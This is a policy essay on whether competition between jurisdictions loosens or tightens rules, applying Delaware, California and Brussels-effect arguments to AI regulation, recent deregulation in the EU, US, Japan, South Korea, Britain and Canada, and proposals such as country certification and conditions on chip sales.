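An American company can choose any state as its legal home, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies have chosen Delaware, which has a million people. New Jersey was the favourite until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened its company law and businesses began moving to Delaware.

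In 1974 William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, called the competition between states for company incorporations a race for the bottom. Managers usually decide where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the fees has a reason to favour managers over shareholders. Cary thought Delaware's courts and legislature had done so, and he proposed federal minimum standards.

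Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that if a state's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in companies based there. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and a rival could buy them cheaply and dismiss the managers. States would therefore compete to offer laws that made companies more valuable. Roberta Romano supported this in 1985 with evidence that share prices tended to rise when companies moved their legal home. She also argued that Delaware's dependence on company fees reassures businesses, because the state would risk losing those fees if it let its law deteriorate.

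Later evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth up to 5% more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, but Guhan Subramanian found that the advantage had disappeared by the end of the 1990s. Lucian Bebchuk argued that both sides could be right about different rules. States may compete both to offer good courts, which benefit everyone, and to protect managers from takeovers, which mainly benefits the managers.

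Delaware has also come under pressure. A Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, and the company moved its legal home to Texas that June. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owners. In the Summer 2026 issue of the magazine *Regulation*, Dorothy Lund and Eric Talley refer to the state's "recent stumbles". The 2025 change looks more like the race Cary described, since controlling owners were threatening to leave.

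Winter's argument works only when the people a bad law would hurt can protect themselves by paying less or going elsewhere. A bank buying fraud-detection software can do that, so a haven with careless rules might lose the bank's business. A pedestrian hit by a driverless lorry can't, and neither can people abroad attacked with a stolen model. Competition between states is therefore more likely to improve AI rules that protect investors and customers than rules that protect everyone else.

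Most American states hardly try to compete with Delaware. Delaware earns about $2 billion a year from companies, or nearly $2,000 per resident. The same sum would be about $50 per resident in California.

### When strict rules spread

California has shown that competition can also make rules stricter. Federal law lets the state set tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, if the federal government agrees, and other states may copy them. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in California. The political scientist David Vogel, who called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), showed that the standards also affected Europe. German manufacturers sold many cars in California and already knew how to meet its limits, so they had little to lose from similar limits at home, which would cost their French and Italian competitors more.

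Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended the idea to the European Union and called it the Brussels effect. Companies often apply EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. She gives five conditions for this:

1. The market is too large and rich to abandon.
2. The government has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. It wants stricter rules than other governments do.
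4. The rules apply to something that can't move away. A company can transfer its money or its headquarters to Dubai, but the customers stay in Europe.
5. Making separate versions for different markets would cost more than following the strictest rule everywhere.

Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them meets all five conditions. AI meets the fifth only partly. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, but a developer can block European users or switch off a feature for them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe. The three researchers think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect governments to set their own policies on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where it benefits them.

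A large market also has more control over what companies sell there than over how they made it. The EU can require an AI doctor to meet its standards before treating a patient in Lyon. It would have much more trouble banning ordinary steel on the grounds that unsupervised robots made it in Abu Dhabi. The EU already charges importers of steel and cement for the carbon emitted in production, so such measures are possible, but they require detailed records from foreign factories. The physical industry in Shulman's scenario is therefore less exposed to the Brussels effect than a chatbot or a medical device would be.

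### Hanson's objection

Everything so far assumes that some government will depart from the international consensus if it can gain enough. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this in *The World Forager Elite* (2020). He believes that excessive American regulation crippled nuclear power, and asks why no other country took advantage. He sees the same pattern in other areas. Most governments copied America's way of allocating radio frequencies, China did not defy the consensus against human cloning, and early in the pandemic no country allowed challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

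Hanson's explanation is that regulators follow a consensus that influential people around the world reach by talking to one another. A regulator whose unusual policy fails gets far more blame than one who fails in the same way as everyone else. The first countries to use a technology also set the initial standards, and cautious officials elsewhere hesitate to set lower ones. A reader of the Roots of Progress newsletter quotes a similar account of nuclear power, in which other countries found it hard to justify lower standards than those of the United States, where the dominant type of reactor came from. Most frontier AI also comes from the United States.

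In *Why Excess Regulation* (2026), Hanson adds that governments adapt much more slowly than businesses, and that people tend to condemn business influence on government as corruption. So the competitive pressure that quickly changes a company's behaviour has less effect on the rules it must follow.

His examples are less uniform than he suggests:

- **Nuclear power.** France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, South Korea has built them relatively cheaply, and China has dozens. Hanson himself concedes that the link with weapons may have led major powers to restrain others, and that few countries are big enough to develop their own approach.
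- **Human cloning.** Britain has allowed scientists to clone embryos for research since 2001. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but few people want to, and it would be very dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs.
- **The pandemic.** Sweden avoided a general lockdown, while China and Russia authorised vaccines before finishing large trials. Britain began infecting volunteers in a challenge trial in early 2021, though by then several vaccines were already in use.

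Small states sometimes go first too. In December 2020, Singapore became the first country to approve the sale of meat grown from animal cells. The United States followed in 2023 and Israel in 2024, but Italy and several American states banned the product.

So Hanson is wrong if he means that nobody ever defects, but the exceptions give more support to a narrower claim, that defectors rarely make others follow. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023 despite decades of French experience next door. About 70 countries authorised Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, but the EU's medicines regulator never did. Cultured meat spread to some countries and provoked bans in others. No large state in these cases clearly loosened its rules because it was losing business to a more permissive one, although the United States had partly done so over Eurodollars.

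AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives another reason to expect few successful defectors. Innovation needs skilled people, capital and the rule of law, which countries that flout international norms usually lack. That argument applies to many countries, but Singapore and the UAE have all three. They would lose a good reputation by defecting, however, which may be why well-governed states usually depart only modestly from the consensus.

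### Would AI's gains be large enough?

The usual reply to Hanson is that the technologies in his examples offered too little economic gain for states to compete over, as Shulman argued about nuclear power. Americans spend roughly $500 billion a year on electricity, less than 2% of GDP, so free nuclear power would have directly saved at most that much. Workers' pay is more than half of GDP. Machines that did a tenth of the work at negligible cost would save about three times as much as free electricity, and full automation would be worth far more. A government could hardly ignore a neighbour whose output was doubling every year.

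Such growth would also change what voters blame officials for. Voters usually blame officials for the disasters they allow but not for the benefits they prevent, because nobody sees those benefits. A successful haven would make them visible. If it ran driverless lorries or AI clinics for several years without serious accidents, other governments would also have evidence that the harm was smaller than they had feared. In the game above, this would lower a strict country's estimate of h, so it might loosen its rules even if no business had left.

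The pandemic counts against this reply, because it cost the world economy trillions of dollars and governments still refused challenge trials in 2020. But if one country had proved that a vaccine worked, every country would have benefited, so the country hosting the trials would have taken most of the risk for a small part of the gain. A country that automates its factories keeps much more of the benefit, at least if its own people own the factories.

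Larger gains might not produce looser rules, either. Savings on labour come from wages that workers lose, and those workers could vote against looser rules. If a haven grew fast enough to frighten the great powers, they might stop selling it chips, which would harm them far less than adopting rules they considered dangerous. The haven's example would persuade other states only if its gains clearly came from its permissive rules, and the figures for AI use showed that people can do a great deal with AI in countries with strict ones.

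### Where the pressure would be strongest

A permissive state puts strong pressure on others to deregulate when an activity can move there, the state has the capacity to host it, and stricter states can't easily keep out what it produces. AI activities differ considerably on all three conditions.

| Activity | Can it move to a small state? | Can strict states shut out the results? | Likely pressure |
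|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | Yes, with enough chips and power | Yes, by restricting use of the model | Moderate |
| Selling AI services online | Very easily | Often, by enforcing the law where customers live | Weak for large markets |
| Early drug trials | Easily | Yes, because their own regulators approve the drug | Moderate |
| Driverless taxis and hospitals | Hardly, since passengers and most patients stay at home | They don't need to | Weak, except as an example |
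| Robot factories | Slowly, with enough land and energy | Only with difficulty | Potentially strong |

But robot factories are also the furthest from existing at scale, and a small state would need years to build enough of them to worry a much larger state.

A large permissive state would put pressure on others much sooner than a small one, because it can absorb more business and other governments already watch it. Lancieri and colleagues consider the United States a possible destination for companies escaping stricter rules. If the United States loosens its rules, other countries may well follow, and a small haven would then lose much of its appeal. Hanson would also expect governments to relax their AI rules at about the same time, because he observes that policy varies much more over time than between countries. In his theory, the cause would be a change in influential opinion, whether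 or not a haven had gone first.

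## Are states loosening AI rules, and can agreements prevent it?

Several governments relaxed or postponed AI rules in 2025 and 2026. Nearly all the reasons officials gave involved the United States, China or problems at home, which suggests that permissive small states such as the UAE did not cause the change.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It forbids a few uses of AI and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In June 2026 EU legislators postponed many of these requirements through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table lists the main dates, from the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

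| Requirement | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people without their consent. The requirements for general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, stayed in force. Legislators also rejected a proposal to let companies skip registering systems that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Start-ups that wanted to test a product in a regulatory sandbox may now have to wait another year.

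Cooley attributes the longest delay mainly to missing technical standards. Without them, companies would have had to prove that they complied before anyone had settled how to measure compliance. That problem came from poor preparation, not foreign competition. The other official reason was competitiveness. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU presented the law as a response to reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Draghi's 2024 report is largely about how far Europe has fallen behind the United States and China.

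Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too strict and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo seems right that most of the Act is intact. A company selling hiring software, for example, got sixteen more months to comply, after which it faces much the same requirements. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while the liberal group and several groups on the right wanted more simplification.

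### The American fight over state laws

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, and his allies in Congress then tried to stop US states from regulating AI. In May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In July, the Senate rejected a pause on such laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

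Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justifies the policy by the need for American "dominance across many domains". TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* quotes the order's claim that, to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money.

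A president can't repeal a state's law, as the privacy group EPIC has consistently argued (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), but federal pressure may still lead the state to change it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complains that it drops many safety and testing requirements. In this case the larger government used lawsuits and funding, rather than competition for business, to push the smaller one to deregulate.

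Congress could still decide how far states can regulate AI. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for a version that would override only the weaker state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

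The Trump administration has also tightened its control of the most capable models. In June 2026, it suspended foreign access to Fable and Mythos and issued an order setting up a review that lets officials see certain frontier models in advance. The review is nominally voluntary, but Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* treats it as another use of executive power. American policy has therefore become looser for most businesses and stricter for frontier developers. A haven could help those developers escape the review only if the US government let them export their models and chips.

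### Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada

These four countries have some power to set their own AI policy, but their markets and AI industries are smaller than those of the United States or China. The table lists the main change in each country.

| | What the government did | Main reason | Foreign rivals or dependence in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Passed its first AI law in May 2025, without bans or penalties | Fear of economic decline | Countries that adopt AI faster |
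| South Korea | Began applying a general AI law in January 2026, with a grace period before fines | To build trust while becoming one of the top three AI powers | The United States and China |
| Britain | Postponed a planned AI bill | Fear of scaring off investment | The United States |
| Canada | Replaced a failed general bill with a strategy of narrower laws and voluntary codes in June 2026 | To win public trust and speed up adoption | Foreign technology companies and great powers |

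Japan and South Korea added AI rules in these two years, so they weren't deregulating. South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, but companies there have new duties. Japan's government wants the country to be the friendliest in the world for developing and using AI, which sounds like the ambition of a regulatory haven. According to Just Security, though, its motive is fear that an ageing society will miss the one technology that might revive it.

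*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts that British ministers had a legitimate worry about overly prescriptive rules. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they also wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, observes in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) that middle powers generally favour voluntary rules and international harmonisation, because most of the powerful AI companies are foreign. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or advised the project. The report groups Singapore with Britain, Canada and Japan, so Singapore may be following the same trend as its larger peers rather than leading them.

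### Companies that threaten to leave

Companies are usually the ones that bring small states into the debate. In its 2025 advice to the White House, Anthropic warned that electricity shortages might force American developers to move overseas, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. OpenAI warned that developers would go where the rules were lighter. In Britain, industry witnesses told Parliament that founders were leaving for the United States and Dubai, and a survey by the business network Tech Nation found that 43% of founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

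A haven could therefore affect other countries' laws without attracting much business, because companies can threaten to move there. This is the best available evidence for Shulman's prediction, but it is weak. Founders can easily consider moving without doing so, and Tech Nation linked the departures to a shortage of capital and skilled staff as well as to regulation. Anthropic complained about power supplies and permits, where a haven like the UAE does have an advantage.

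Lancieri and colleagues analyse such threats as a sequence of moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, for instance by serving the country from abroad. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its law to foreign conduct, and companies facing stricter enforcement can leave the market. Each side tries to guess how far the other will go. A company could credibly threaten to leave only Estonia, which would cost it little, but leaving the whole EU would cost it a great deal.

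Companies can also try to shape rules before they take effect. Lancieri and colleagues think that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in shaping the EU's rules, and that technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises many of them on behalf of the whole EU. A small state that depends on a few large companies is especially vulnerable to this influence, and may present permissive rules as its own choice when the companies in effect chose them.

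The published version of the paper, Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a dilemma for governments. If their rules differ, companies can move to the laxest country. If each government responds by enforcing its own rules more aggressively, companies must build different products for different markets and lose economies of scale. Groups of like-minded countries may then harmonise their rules, though rivalry pushes them towards isolation. A small country with lax rules would suffer badly from isolation because it has few customers at home.

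### A large state claims the gains

The US president's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026. The title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The White House, on its page introducing the paper, credits the administration with laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance" through innovation, infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports. Under the small-state argument, a similar divergence would occur, but a small country with permissive rules would lead it.

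The paper is stronger evidence of what the American government intends than of what deregulation achieves. Presidential advisers have reason to praise the president's policies. The United States also led in AI investment before Trump returned to office, attracting $109 billion of private money in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. The Council concedes that AI's future effects are uncertain and that the short run may be volatile.

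Still, the intention matters, because the small-state argument requires larger rivals to hold back for years. In the earlier examples, even a state that doubled its output every year stayed behind if a rival fifty times its size followed within four years. The American government openly expects AI to divide the world into leaders and laggards, and it blames regulation for slowing its companies. It isn't waiting for another country to move first, and it is unlikely to hold back while a small state pulls ahead.

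American deregulation leaves some openings for havens. State laws, local planning and professional licensing still restrict what companies can do, and an executive order can't let an AI system practise medicine. A haven might get ahead in fields like these, but it would gain much less from permitting what Texas already permits.

### Does sacrificing regulation pay?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments are giving up safety for nothing. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that the national security benefits of speed outweigh any harm oversight could prevent. This belief assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

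He disputes the first with figures from Stanford's AI Index. In a ranking where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. China narrowed these gaps with about a tenth of the United States' computing infrastructure. Models had become much cheaper to run, developers published many of them openly, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

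These figures probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. By the end of 2024 the best models answered around nine in ten MMLU questions correctly, which left little room for a gap in scores. American companies also have stronger models internally than the ones they release. But even after a generous correction, the American lead is months rather than decades. Whether that is enough depends on how fast growth becomes, which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about.

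Abiri's first point is both good and bad for a small state. A haven needs foreign technology to spread to it, but the faster technology spreads, the more the haven's lead depends on the factories and power stations it has already built.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that good regulation can speed companies up. Britain's financial sandbox cut authorisation time by 40%. A 1992 reform let the American drug regulator charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Its median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months before the reform to 9.9 months in the most recent period. IBM found that adopting shared standards for tracking where data comes from cut the time to clear data for use by about 60%.

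An obvious objection is that these examples compare good regulation with bad regulation rather than with no regulation. A 9.9-month review still takes longer than having no review. IBM's standards were also its own choice, not a legal requirement. Abiri's evidence that investors want clear rules comes from a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI. The GDPR studies described earlier found that a strict technology law reduced investment and the number of new apps.

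Abiri's two points also conflict. He reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for about six months, as evidence that China regulates too. But if a lead lasts only months, a six-month delay can erase it. He partly answers this by noting that regulators later approved most leading Chinese models within weeks, once they had standardised the paperwork. He also admits that badly designed rules slow companies down, and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank banking law cost American banks over $50 billion a year. His evidence therefore supports quick, clear regulation by a small state, but it doesn't show that such a state would grow faster than one with fewer rules.

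His third point is the strongest. AI without safeguards could first help criminals and propagandists, then people trying to make biological weapons, and eventually escape human control. A country that races ahead faces these dangers too, and its rivals soon have the same tools. But a country that regulates alone is still exposed to models built elsewhere. Supporters of deregulation can therefore accept Abiri's account of the danger and still doubt that one country's restraint would reduce it much, which is a reason for countries to seek an agreement.

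### When developers slow down by themselves

Companies can also hold back without any law. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

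In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The estimated effect is small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and because other developers don't have to wait.

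A state with permissive AI rules would gain very little from a pause like Anthropic's. The pause applies wherever the company operates, so moving a data centre to Abu Dhabi wouldn't avoid it. If developers don't release their best models, hospitals and factories in the permissive state also have to use older ones, whatever the local law allows. Rival developers would probably gain the most, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China.

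In July 2026 leading scientists from several frontier developers, joined by 1,300 other people, called on the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, Just Security reports. If the United States alone required a pause by law, however, some researchers and investors might leave for a country without one. They would need chips there, and the US government, having just halted training at home, would have strong reason to stop exporting chips to that country.

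### The minimum tax as a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that without coordination, companies can relocate to avoid strict rules, and that harm can cross borders. It adds that coordination limits national sovereignty and leaves less room for experiments, which a well-regulated small state might do best. Agreements so far require little. According to Abiri, the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again.

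The 15% global minimum tax is much harder to undermine. It applies to multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million, and if a haven refuses to join, other governments can collect the difference. Under the same principle, a government would enforce its AI safety rules on its own companies wherever they worked. An American developer training a model in the UAE would still have to pass American tests, so it would gain nothing by moving there to avoid them.

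However, a government can't make up for another country's weak safety rules as easily as it can for low taxes. It can collect missing tax from a company's head office, but it can't inspect a foreign laboratory without the host's permission. It also has no power over a company based entirely in the haven.

The tax has several gaps that an AI agreement might repeat:

- **Real activity.** Companies can exclude a return on their buildings, equipment and wages, which will eventually be 5% a year. Take a gigawatt data centre with $4.9 billion of annual profit and equipment worth $19 billion on average over its life. The exclusion would cut the minimum tax from $735 million to about $590 million. A haven with real factories can therefore undercut others more than one with only letterboxes.
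- **Refundable credits.** The rules count certain cash-like credits as income instead of as a tax cut. If a company earns $100, pays $15 and gets $10 back, it has really paid 5%. On paper it has paid 15 ÷ 110, or 13.6%. Singapore introduced a credit of this type in 2024.
- **The American exemption.** Because of the exemption agreed in January 2026, a haven now has less reason to charge American multinationals the full 15% itself.

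The American exemption matters most for AI because American companies own so much of the industry. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but companies can average their rates across countries. If an American company paid 25% on $10 billion of profit in Germany and nothing on $10 billion in a tax haven, the United States would collect roughly $270 million, whereas the global minimum would bring in $1.5 billion.

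Small states can fairly complain that they agreed to give up low tax rates, one of their few advantages over countries with large markets, and the largest country then obtained an exemption for its own companies. The United States and China could easily do the same with an agreement on AI safety, exempting their leading developers while holding Singapore to the full standard. Small members did get some flexibility under the tax agreement, since the EU has let Estonia postpone the tax until the end of 2029.

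### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes an international agreement on AI. A new organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. It would certify countries rather than companies or models, so it would have at most a couple of hundred to inspect. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

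The import ban makes lax rules expensive for a haven that lives by exporting. Let r be the haven's profit on each sale under lax rules divided by its profit under approved rules, and let s be the share of its sales that go to certified countries. If it can't find other customers, it does better by complying when

s > 1 − 1 ÷ r.

For the ban to work, certified countries need to buy at least a third of the haven's output if lax rules raise its profit by half, and at least 90% if the rules raise it tenfold. The ban would therefore work well against a haven that saves a little on safety tests, and badly against the kind Shulman describes, where the refusal to sell chips would matter more.

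A small state could try to evade certification by passing the required law and then enforcing it loosely, as some ship registers do. It could also send goods through a certified neighbour, since nobody can tell by looking at a steel beam whether unsupervised robots made it. The proposal covers only civilian AI, which would tempt governments to label projects as military.

Trager and his co-authors used the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, as one of their models. The task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The UAE was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and reformed its controls to get off it, although foreign direct investment kept rising while it was listed.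 In 2016 the task force's evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for identifying who really owns companies, but the task force never put it on the list.

Certification could treat small states just as unevenly. Large members would write the standards, and they would be hard to exclude because everyone needs their markets. A poor country could fail simply because it had too few examiners. Singapore and Estonia would probably pass early, and certification would give them a commercial advantage for their careful administration. Such an agreement would reward good regulation and make lax rules less valuable.

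### Conditions on chip sales

Few countries control the supply of chips, so setting conditions on chip sales requires fewer governments to agree. The United States already sets conditions for the UAE, but they concern who uses the chips, who owns the buyer, and whether hardware ends up in China. The same licences could require the host country to inspect large training runs or report serious accidents, and these requirements would apply to a country with loose AI rules before it had built anything.

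The buyer can get around such conditions by renting computing power in a third country, using Chinese chips, or relying on smaller models that need less hardware. Middlemen can also lie about where chips are going. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about the final destination of equipment that may have contained Nvidia chips. The case shows how a small trading hub can become a route for evasion even when its government enforces the law.

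The risk of unfair treatment is greater here than with certification, because the seller alone decides what counts as compliance. The January 2025 American rule capped sales to Singapore and Estonia despite their good institutions, and G42 now has to "become" American to keep its exemption. A small state could reasonably ask for published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an independent appeal, which companies also want from a good regulator, but the state can do little to insist on them unless other buyers ask too.
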